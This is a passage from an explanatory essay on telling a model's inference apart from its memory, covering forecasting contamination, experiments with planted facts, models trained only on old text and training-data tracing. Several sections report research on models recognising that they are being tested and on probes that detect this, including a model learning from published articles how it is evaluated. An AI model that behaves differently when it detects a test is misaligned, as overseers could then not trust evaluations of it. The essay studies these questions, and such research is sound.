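Real question sets have the same flaw. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher collects questions from 2021 that have since been settled. One is whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have been settled with a no. A model that knows when the researcher collected the questions can infer this answer without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10%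 in another, had answers that could be inferred from timing. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Some researchers have a language model write forecasting questions from later news reports. One set made this way included the question of whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set, so the questions evidently contained shortcuts.

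Search tools can also reveal what happened after the forecast date. Google lets a user limit results to a past period, but a page may have changed since its stated date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. A program can filter out such pages if it detects them.

The order of the results is a harder problem. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology near the top, although it became internationally famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even if every page were old, the selection would still hint at later events, because today's search engine has learned from them. Checking the pages for later facts would not remove that hint. A researcher would need an older search system or a simple one that only matches words, and the model would probably find less useful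 material with either.

Paleka and colleagues don't show that these leaks raised any published score by a particular amount. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, looked for leaks in its own backtest of Claude Opus 5. It checked a sample of the model's search queries and found no terms that made sense only in hindsight. But it could not rule out a subtler advantage. A model trained closer to the forecast dates has more of the recent news in its training data, which may help it search more effectively even if that data doesn't include the outcomes.

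### Contests about events still to come

No model can have stored the outcome of an event that has not happened. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, gives this as a reason to trust its FutureEval tournaments, in which AI systems and people forecast the same future events.

AI systems have done very well under these conditions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two of them took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in September 2026. A third system came fifth, and no AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and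 the longer they stayed close.

Winning a contest is imperfect evidence of skill, partly because hundreds of people and systems entered and some were bound to be lucky. Contestants can also gamble to win. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of coming first rather than the accuracy of each forecast. Hindustan Times adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

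FutureEval more carefully compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus scores each question as 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability the professionals gave it. Equal probabilities score 0. If the bots gave the outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score about −18.

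*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season. The last column shows this score converted back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
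| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 (May to August) | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is far too small to show that they were better than the bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points in each direction, so either team could be moderately better. Averages like these are noisy because one confident mistake can shift them a lot. If the bots gave an outcome 5%, the professionals gave it 20%, and it happened, the bots would score −139 on that question, enough to lower their average over 100 questions by 1.4 points.

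Individually, people still did somewhat better than bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. But the improvement since 2025 is much larger than the uncertainty, and remembering outcomes cannot explain it.

### Base rates, news and borrowed forecasts

A bot can forecast well without using subtle clues. The simplest method is to use base rates, or how often events of a given kind occur. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved to no. A bot that used only this fact and gave every question a 33% chance of yes would average nearly six points more than one that always gave 50%. FutureSearch found that most of Claude Opus 5's wins in its backtest came from correctly forecasting that something was unlikely to happen before a deadline.

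The professionals know about base rates too, so this method alone would not let the bots catch up with them. It may still make the two teams look more alike, because both will stay near the base rate and score about the same on questions where nobody can find much useful evidence.

News searches probably account for much more. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes AI's main advantage as the ability to do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's system read Amharic election results published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. If a document already contains most of the answer, finding that document takes skill but not much inference. A question can still be open on the contest's website after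 the deciding fact is public.

A bot can also copy other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about AI's performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad that people had been betting on, and explaining their bets, since May 2023. A model could find the odds online or remember them from training. Asking only about future events does not prevent this, because the model would be recalling a forecast rather than an outcome. In the spring FutureEval tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots competing against them, but the bots may still have found betting odds on similar questions elsewhere.

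The same issue affects ForecastBench, another continuing test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI's forecasts, if anchored to market prices, will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but Paleka and colleagues had raised a similar concern. They propose openly giving models the market's forecasts and measuring how much the models improve on them.

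Betting profits are one such measure, since copying the market's price earns nothing. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on $100,000 invested on the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is not typical. Either result could also come from reading the news faster rather than judging its implications better.

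To separate these abilities, Metaculus would need to give the same model the same future questions with and without news and market prices. It did something close to this in the spring, when it ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements, including one with no research. The bot without research scored lower than the one using Metaculus's usual news service, but the difference could have been due to chance.

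## Facts planted so that the answer cannot be remembered

Contests on future events rule out memory of the outcome, but the organisers can't control which clues a bot will find, and they may wait months for the results. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a fact. They write many training examples that each contain a little indirect evidence of the fact but don't state it, train an existing model further on them, and then ask the model for the fact. A correct answer could still be a lucky guess, but the model can't have recalled it from a document, because no document contained it.

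Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment of this kind in *Connecting the Dots*. They worried that if a developer deleted every text that states a dangerous fact, for instance about making a pathogen, the model might still piece the fact together from hints in the remaining texts.

### An unnamed city

The researchers picked Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave only the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city at least 2,000 km away, so no close neighbour could reveal the answer. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result, so that the model couldn't match it with a memorised figure.

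One example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. The places at that distance form a huge circle, which crosses Nova Scotia, France, Algeria and Mali. Another example put the city at 11,800 km from Santiago in Chile. Allowing for the added error, the places that fit both distances form a strip from the sea near Iceland, through Britain and France, to Sardinia. A third example put the city north of Kinshasa, which doesn't narrow the strip, because all of it is north of Kinshasa. If another example gave a distance of 3,200 km from Cairo, the strip would shrink to northern France, Belgium and the areas just around them, where Paris is by far the largest city.

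The model never saw these clues side by side. After training, the researchers asked it which city the code stood for. The question contained no distances, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs and not counting refusals.

A model might answer "Paris" only because Paris is famous, so the researchers measured how often it named each city regardless of the code in the question, and used that as a baseline. A model that always named one of the five cities but could not match codes to cities would score 20%. The researchers also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in the city behind a code, with the wrong options taken from nearby countries. GPT-3.5 gave the right dish a probability of 57% on average, although it first had to work out the country from the code.

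When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been trained on them, it did no better than its baseline. This suggests that the trained model had identified the city during training, not when it was asked. It may have already stored "City 50337 is Paris" by the time of the question, but it first had to infer that link from distances.

The researchers chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 had trouble telling lesser-known cities from famous ones in the same country. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The 56% figure therefore applies to favourable cases. Models made the same kind of mistake with Bellingcat's photograph of Noordwijk, choosing the better-known resort of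 Scheveningen.

### Coins and hidden functions

The other tasks replaced geography with statistics and arithmetic.

| Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single flips of four named coins | Each coin's bias | GPT-3.5 learned which way a coin leaned but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones; GPT-4 did well at both |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | The rule behind each function | GPT-3.5 could write most of the simple rules in Python but struggled with rules such as 3x + 2 |
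| Inputs and outputs from two functions, mixed and unnamed | Which two of five possible functions they were | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average |

The coins show how much evidence a model can combine. Some coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time and others 80%, and each example reported one flip. After 122 flips, the observed share typically differs from the true one by about four percentage points, and the midpoint between the two biases is five points away. Even the best statistical method would therefore need at least 122 flips to pick the right bias nine times out of ten.

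When asked directly, every model preferred 80%, so the answers alone didn't show which models had been trained on the 80% coins. But those models' probabilities showed a stronger preference for 80%, and the researchers could use that difference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

Some of GPT-3.5's errors on the functions are hard to explain except as partial inference. It never succeeded on x + 5, but it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had evidently inferred that the function added a small number. It was right about 65% of the time on x − 1, and the researchers could not explain the difference. It also did well on x + 883, a rule too unusual for the model to have encountered many times before.

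GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both models took. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples like those in training, so its advantage lay in using the hidden fact afterwards. Treutlein and colleagues still concluded that models of that generation were unlikely to do this with the more complex facts that worried them. Their examples were unusually clean, whereas in ordinary training data the hints are scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences.

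### Joining two facts

The food question required the model to combine a planted fact with a familiar one. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this ability on its own. They told models outright, in separate training documents, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born.

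They invented 693 such trios. For 450 of them, the training also included the combined question with its answer, to teach the models how to join two facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, could state those facts, and could generally answer the combined question when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance.

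| The two facts | Answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Some correct |
| Both invented, both in the prompt | Some correct |
| One invented, one familiar from ordinary training | About 20% correct |

The failure was more complete than with the coins. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, the correct city was not even slightly more probable than a city taken at random from another question.

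The researchers tried to fix this in two ways. A model processes a prompt through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace. If training had stored the facts in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time. The researchers first forced the model to store facts about marriages in earlier layers than facts about birthplaces, but accuracy did not improve. They also rewarded the model for internally representing Hay at the right moment, and that didn't help either.

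For the mixed case, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. No document had connected her with Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the 20% accuracy proves that a model can combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. When asked directly, Llama gave about 65% of the familiar facts correctly, so it succeeded in roughly three out of ten cases where it had learned both facts. The researchers were surprised that one familiar fact is enough and left the reason open.

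These results are a reason not to conclude too much from either a model's success or its failure. When a model correctly names the spouse of a famous singer, both facts may have appeared in one article in its training data. A model that fails on Russ and Hay may do better with facts that appeared there in hundreds of contexts.

### Later experiments

Later work has mostly moved from hidden facts about the world to hidden facts about the model's own training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several experiments from 2025. In one, models trained on examples of insecure code could then report that the code they write is insecure. In another, models trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave generally as though they belonged to the 19th century.

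The insecure-code result is more like the City 50337 result, because the model put into words a pattern it had seen only through examples. The bird-name result is weaker evidence of inference, since old bird names occur in old books and training on them could bring out the rest of those books' style without the model working out any date.

These experiments are strong evidence that models can infer unstated facts from training data. They are a weaker guide to how reliably current models do so, because the success rates above come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and small open models, all several generations old. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues saw signs that larger models depended less on written steps, but those models might also have memorised more of the answers.

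### Models that stop in 1930

An alternative to inventing facts is to train a model from scratch only on text written up to a chosen year, so that everything discovered later is new to it. Telling a modern model to ignore later events is a poor substitute, as the experiments with GPT-4o and share prices showed. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions are least reliable when the later knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect.

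In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also tested models of this kind on Python, a programming language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few sample programs, and the models had 100 attempts at each exercise. Every correct solution was a single line or a small change to a sample. In the best example, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

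Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but changing one sign is among the more obvious edits, and a model with 100 attempts needs to try it only once. The scores rose slowly with model size but stayed far below those of similar models trained on the web, which contains plenty of code.

The researchers also measured how surprising later events were to the model. They converted the probability it gave to a short description of each event into bits (−log₂ of the probability) and divided by the description's length in bytes. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ would score 1.2 bits per byte. Across nearly 5,000 events, surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is good evidence that the model hadn't learned about most of those events, but not that it could predict them.

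Models trained on old text have not yet inferred much of what people learned later. They are small, and their training text is poor. In one comparison, a model trained on machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power, because the machine transcriptions contained so many errors. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

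### How later text gets in

Training a model on old text rules out memory of later events only if the text really is old. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a model might have guessed his name, but it could not have inferred the titles of the laws. The released version also reproduces some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Misdated documents can cause this, as can modern introductions or footnotes in old books.

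Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the problem by asking several such models about historical events. An answer passed their strict test if it gave the right year and correct information that was not already in the question. Their looser test did not require the year.

| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events, strict | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
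|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, their own model | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events do not rule out that the models read about those events, because the models also fail on most earlier events, which they should know. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. If it can describe only 6.2% of the later events it read about, the same rate as for earlier events, that one success suggests that its training text included about 16 later events. The true number could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be one. Talkie passed the strict test on no later events, although its makers know that its training text included some later history.

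Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to their sources. The library catalogue may date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a text from before 1913.

*SciTBERT* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a family of models with cutoffs at the end of each year from 2013 to 2025. The developers date each document by the latest time it could have been written. They also build a new token vocabulary for every model, because even a list of common word pieces can reveal which words later became popular.

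A model's name can also be misleading about its training data. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has several versions. The model page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* warns that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, that version had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. By then Hendrik Lorentz had published equations that became central to special relativity. If the model "discovered" part of that theory, the year in its name would make the step look larger than it was.

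### The 1911 test

According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, doubts that language models could pass. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for the leap from experience to a new explanatory idea. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle whether he is right, because somebody had already posed the questions.

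The choice of year matters because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. If that was the leap, a model with a fair training set would start from that idea, and the test would mainly cover the years of work that followed. But most of the relevant papers were in German, and both talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English. The examiners would also have to avoid hints such as asking whether gravity might be a matter of geometry.

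For now, we could learn little from a failure about the limits of language models in general, because a model that can barely change a sign in a short program won't produce a theory of gravity. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems that prove new theorems today.

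### From planted facts to photographs, writers and tests

These experiments refute the general objection that a model can state a hidden fact only if some document stated it first. They don't show what happened in any particular case, and they are more relevant to some of the earlier cases than to others.

These experiments are the least similar to the photograph cases. GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 examples for each city, while o3 had one picture of a beach. Combining thousands of weak clues is a different skill from inferring a lot from a few, and Treutlein and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest number that would be enough. GPT-3.5's clues were also in its training data, whereas a photograph's clues are in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 was given distances in the prompt instead, it failed to use them, even when there were 200. That is weak evidence against o3, which is newer and writes out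 its reasoning. The experiments do support part of the explanation for o3's beach guess, that a model can assemble background knowledge, such as what a certain coast looks like, from texts that never state it in one place.

Authorship is a much closer match. To store a profile of Kelsey Piper's style, a model has to generalize from many separate columns, as GPT-3.5 did from the distances. This is probably easier than identifying Paris, since her name is on the columns. Claude also kept attributing a Finnish writer's work to the better-known Kaj Sotala, which resembles the preference for Istanbul over Ankara.

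The most relevant result for test recognition is an older one that Treutlein and colleagues describe. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and the models then behaved as described. A model could similarly learn from published articles how companies test AI systems, and use that knowledge in a conversation that never mentions testing. The experiment shows a way this could happen, but not how often it does.

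Balesni and colleagues warn against taking reassurance from the failures with Russ and Hay. A model that couldn't join those two facts silently might still work out silently that someone is testing it, because the facts it needs may all be in the prompt, or be much better learned than trivia about an invented couple. Under those conditions, their models sometimes succeeded without writing anything down.

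## What each control rules out and what it leaves open

In each of the seven cases, a model stated a hidden fact and sceptics offered a less impressive explanation. Researchers then set up a control, a comparison for which the two explanations predict different results. The table gives one important control for each case, its result and the explanation that remains.

| Feat | Sceptical explanation | Control | Result | Still standing |
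|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph | A stored copy | Unpublished photographs | Di Gisi and colleagues: Gemini 3 Pro right on the country for 93%, on the exact position for 66% | Inference for countries; inference or stored views for exact spots |
| Naming a writer | Stored text | Unpublished peer reviews | Desai and colleagues: Claude Fable 5.2 right for 55% | Inference from a stored profile, using style, subject or both |
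| Recognising a test | Exam layout | Layout crossed with purpose | Devbunova: standard probe labelled 94.5% of real requests in exam layout as tests | Layout, for this probe; other clues, for large models at work |
| Naming the faulty file | Stored bugs and fixes | No code shown; newer bugs | Prathifkumar and colleagues: 73% on the benchmark, about 35% on bugs from 2025 | Inference from the report, plus recall or knowledge of the project |
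| Solving mathematics problems | Stored questions | Only the first 60% of each question shown | Wu and colleagues: Qwen completed 54.6% of MATH-500 and none of a later test | Recall of many old questions; inference for new proofs |
| Forecasting | Stored outcomes | Events still to come | Wilson: best bots 0.26 points behind professionals | Inference, base rates, fast reading or copied forecasts |
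| Stating a planted fact | A document that states it | No such document | Treutlein and colleagues: GPT-3.5 named the hidden city 56% of the time | Inference during training |

### Why one control is not enough

Testing a model on private material or on items from after its training cutoff rules out recall of a stored copy. Outsiders cannot check a private set, though, and any example that researchers publish is no longer private. A set of later items can be public and so open to checking, but a later item may closely resemble an earlier one, and published cutoffs are only approximate. With either control, the model can still draw on what it learned in training about an item's surroundings, such as other hikers' pictures of a trail, a writer's public columns or the layout of Django. Neither control prevents a leak through a search tool or an account's settings.

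Experiments with planted facts rule out the possibility that a document states the answer, but they supplied far more clues than a holiday photograph does. They show that models can combine clues, and tests on private material show that models also succeed on natural cases where no copy exists. Together, these results make inference a plausible explanation for the successes on private material.

Removing a cue is most informative when the model still succeeds. A model that can give the line numbers of a fix without seeing the bug report must have stored them. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the cue could have been evidence for an inference or a trigger for a memory. Researchers also need to know how well a model could do without the cue, which for the bug reports was about 35%.

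Altering a cue usually reveals more than removing it, because recall and inference then predict different answers and not just different scores. If a physicist changes a published calculation from five dimensions to four, a model relying on recall should give the old answer. Similarly, Willison describes how Sam Patterson gave o3 photographs with false GPS coordinates for Bangkok. This tested reliance on metadata more sensitively than deleting the coordinates would have, because even partial reliance should have moved o3's answer towards Bangkok.

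When two features usually occur together, a researcher can build examples of all four combinations, as Devbunova did with layout and purpose. This separates only the features the researcher thought of, and in her data purpose was still correlated with source. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a later study of open models, says her retrained probe recovered a genuine signal of context, which is a stronger claim than her data support.

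Measuring false alarms shows whether the model's reports carry any information at all. It doesn't separate recall from inference, since a model that had memorised every answer would also raise few false alarms. But the other controls can mislead without it. For example, a model that named Kelsey Piper as the author of every essay would pass a test on her unpublished drafts. The peer-review study used private material and also had a check of this kind, since its reviews came from thousands of people.

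Alterations work best when combined with new items. An alteration can lower a score either by disrupting memory or by making the task harder. Researchers can separate these effects by making the same change to items the model cannot have stored, as Chen and colleagues did with their disguised programming projects.

### A worked test

Suppose researchers want to know how much memorizing photographs helps a model locate them. They collect 100 photographs that have been on public websites for years and 100 unpublished ones. An answer counts as correct if it is within 25 km of the true location. They then repeat the test on the unpublished photographs after masking clues to the location, such as signs, road markings and distinctive plants. All the figures in this example are invented.

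| Photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| 100 public | 82% |
| 100 private | 66% |
| The same private photographs, telling details masked | 20% |

The gap between public and private is 16 percentage points, some of which could be chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100), or about 6.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 4 to 28 points.

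The gap measures how much stored copies help only if the two groups are equally hard. If the public photographs mostly show tourist sights and the private ones show ordinary streets, the model might do 16 points better on the public group without having stored any of them. Readers' trials in Astral Codex Ten found roughly this difference between famous and ordinary places. An easy private group, as IMAGEO-Bench's probably was, can also hide a real effect of memory.

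One check is to give both groups to an older model whose training ended before anyone posted the public photographs. If it also does 16 points worse on the private group, that group is probably harder. This check is imperfect because an older model may be weak at different things.

It would be better to send a photographer back to the 100 public spots to take a new picture of each from the same position, in similar light and at the same time of year. Every place would then appear in both groups. Suppose the model locates both pictures for 62 places, only the old one for 20, only the new one for 4 and neither for 14. The totals are still 82% and 66%, but the margin shrinks from about 12 points to about 9, because differences between places no longer add noise. (The standard error is now √((0.24 − 0.16²)/100), where 0.24 is the share of places with one success and one failure.)

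The 16 points would now be a fair estimate of what a stored copy adds. The model would also have located 66 places from pictures it could not have stored. It could still have matched those pictures to other people's photographs of the same spots. To test for that, the researchers would need places that nobody had photographed but that were otherwise just as easy to identify, and such places would be hard to find.

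The fall from 66% to 20% shows that masking removed something the model needs, but not how the model had used it. The model could reason from a shop sign or use it to recognize a street it had memorized. Large grey patches might also confuse the model whatever they cover, so the researchers should also mask equally large areas of sky and plain road. Some of the remaining 20% could come from default guesses. If 10% of the private photographs came from around Paris, a model that always answered "Paris" would score 10%.

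### Leaked answers and harder tasks

A model may get credit for inference when the answer had leaked to it. For example, Claude Code had access to an account holder's email address when it named the writer of a text. Backtest questions can also reveal their answers through when or how they were written. Leaks are easy to miss because a leaked answer looks like an impressive success.

To detect leaks, researchers can include items that nobody could solve from the cues, such as a photograph of a blank indoor wall. If a model can name the town the wall is in, it must be getting the location from something other than what the picture shows. Alexander's close-up of a lawn was nearly such an item, and o3's failure to place it in Michigan is mildly reassuring, because a leak through the image files should have helped with the lawn as much as with the rocks in Nepal.

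The opposite error is to blame memory when a control has only made the task harder. The long sums may have done this for Qwen, and the shuffled sentences may have done it for the models that identified novelists. The choice of score can also exaggerate the role of memory, as it did when researchers required a model to name every file that a fix changed.

Which error does more harm depends on who uses the result. If a company buys a coding tool because of its score on a contaminated benchmark, the tool may do worse on the company's own code. Someone who wrongly believes that models only recognise famous places may post a photograph that reveals an address.

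### Tracing an answer to the training data

None of the seven cases traced a model's answers back to particular training documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that attempts this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, to find the longest run of words at each point in an answer that also appears in the data. This avoids reading through the data for each search. The tool keeps long runs that contain uncommon words and displays up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

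In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition, and the tool found one line of its working word for word in the training data. The line was a standard calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The model may have learned it from the matching document, but the match doesn't show that the model had stored the solution. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer.

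Finding no match proves even less, partly because OLMoTrace looks only for identical wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers changed the names in pieces of code, then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace worked for pieces of about 7 tokens but did badly on those longer than 15, because every changed name breaks up the matching text.

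The result also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. Spiesberger and colleagues found a reworded equivalent for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they considered only the closest match for each problem, and for 76% when they checked the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. They searched only 1% of the data from the main stage of training, so the true share is probably higher.

Filtering by the developer doesn't rule out test items in the training data either. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that Olmo 3's developers had already filtered. The developers have since corrected this. The researchers also estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded equivalents of test items. Extra training with equivalents of MuSR problems at that rate raised scores on other MuSR problems by 10 to 11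 percentage points.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. In some cases near copies or shorter fragments had remained in the data, and in others the text followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. With a much stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

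A model can complete a passage without having seen an exact copy of it. This slightly weakens the completion test that Wu and colleagues used on Qwen, but not enough to make Qwen's scores trustworthy. Given only the first 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 questions, while Llama completed 0.6%. Predictable wording should have helped both models, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if Qwen had seen only near copies of the questions, MATH-500 would still be contaminated.

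### Documents that changed the answer

In their 2024 study of factual and mathematical questions, Ruis and colleagues estimated each document's effect on an answer instead of looking for shared wording. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare, but nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. Instead, they approximated the effect with the formula

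influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here L is the model's error on the document, and −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the model's parameters would shift if that document counted slightly more in training. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of such shifts on *f*, a measure of how probable the answer is. To test these estimates, the researchers removed high-ranking documents from a smaller set of training data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

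The most influential documents often stated the answer to a factual question but rarely the answer to a calculation. Some of the documents that stated facts were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for matching English words would miss them. Individual documents also usually had less influence on answers to calculations than on answers to factual questions.

The researchers acknowledge that they examined only a sample of the training data, so the models may have copied their calculations from rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, and they are probably right. For 13 of the 20 two-step arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, but the documents containing them had little influence. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract small numbers.

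The same method could in principle help explain guesses from photographs. If a model recalled a beach, a few documents that show or name it should have a large influence on the answer, whereas if it worked out the location from clues, the influence should be spread over many documents about grasses, sand and weather. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading commercial models because they don't have the training data or the models' weights.

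### Changing a step inside the model

Researchers can also interfere with a model while it works, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it completed it with "Austin". The model might have stored a similar sentence, or it might have inferred, without writing out the steps, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

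Researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and used it to find patterns of internal activity that corresponded to concepts such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Then they changed those patterns in the original model. When they suppressed "Dallas", the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" pattern with the California pattern from a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

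This is strong evidence for a real intermediate step. If the model had only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should not have produced the capital of California. However, the researchers also found a more direct route to the answer alongside the two-step one. A model can therefore use both recall and inference to reach the same answer, and the question of which one produced it may have no single correct answer.

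Balesni and colleagues' models could not combine two invented facts from separate documents without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues' example used very familiar facts about Dallas and Texas, so the two results are compatible. Lindsey and colleagues' examples are also selected successes, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To test a guess about a beach's location in the same way, researchers would have to find the model's internal pattern for a species of dune grass, replace it with the pattern for another species, and see whether the model named a different coast. If the model relies on thousands of small associations, there may be no single pattern to replace.

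Changing a model's internal activity is a stricter test than reading it with a probe. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trained probes to predict whether a small model would follow an error in its own written reasoning. The probes did much better than always guessing the most common outcome. But in 11,556 trials, pushing the model's activity along a probe's direction did not change its behaviour as predicted. Pushing along eight directions at once changed its behaviour in only about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. This is another reason to be careful with probes for test recognition.

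### How far stated reasoning can be trusted

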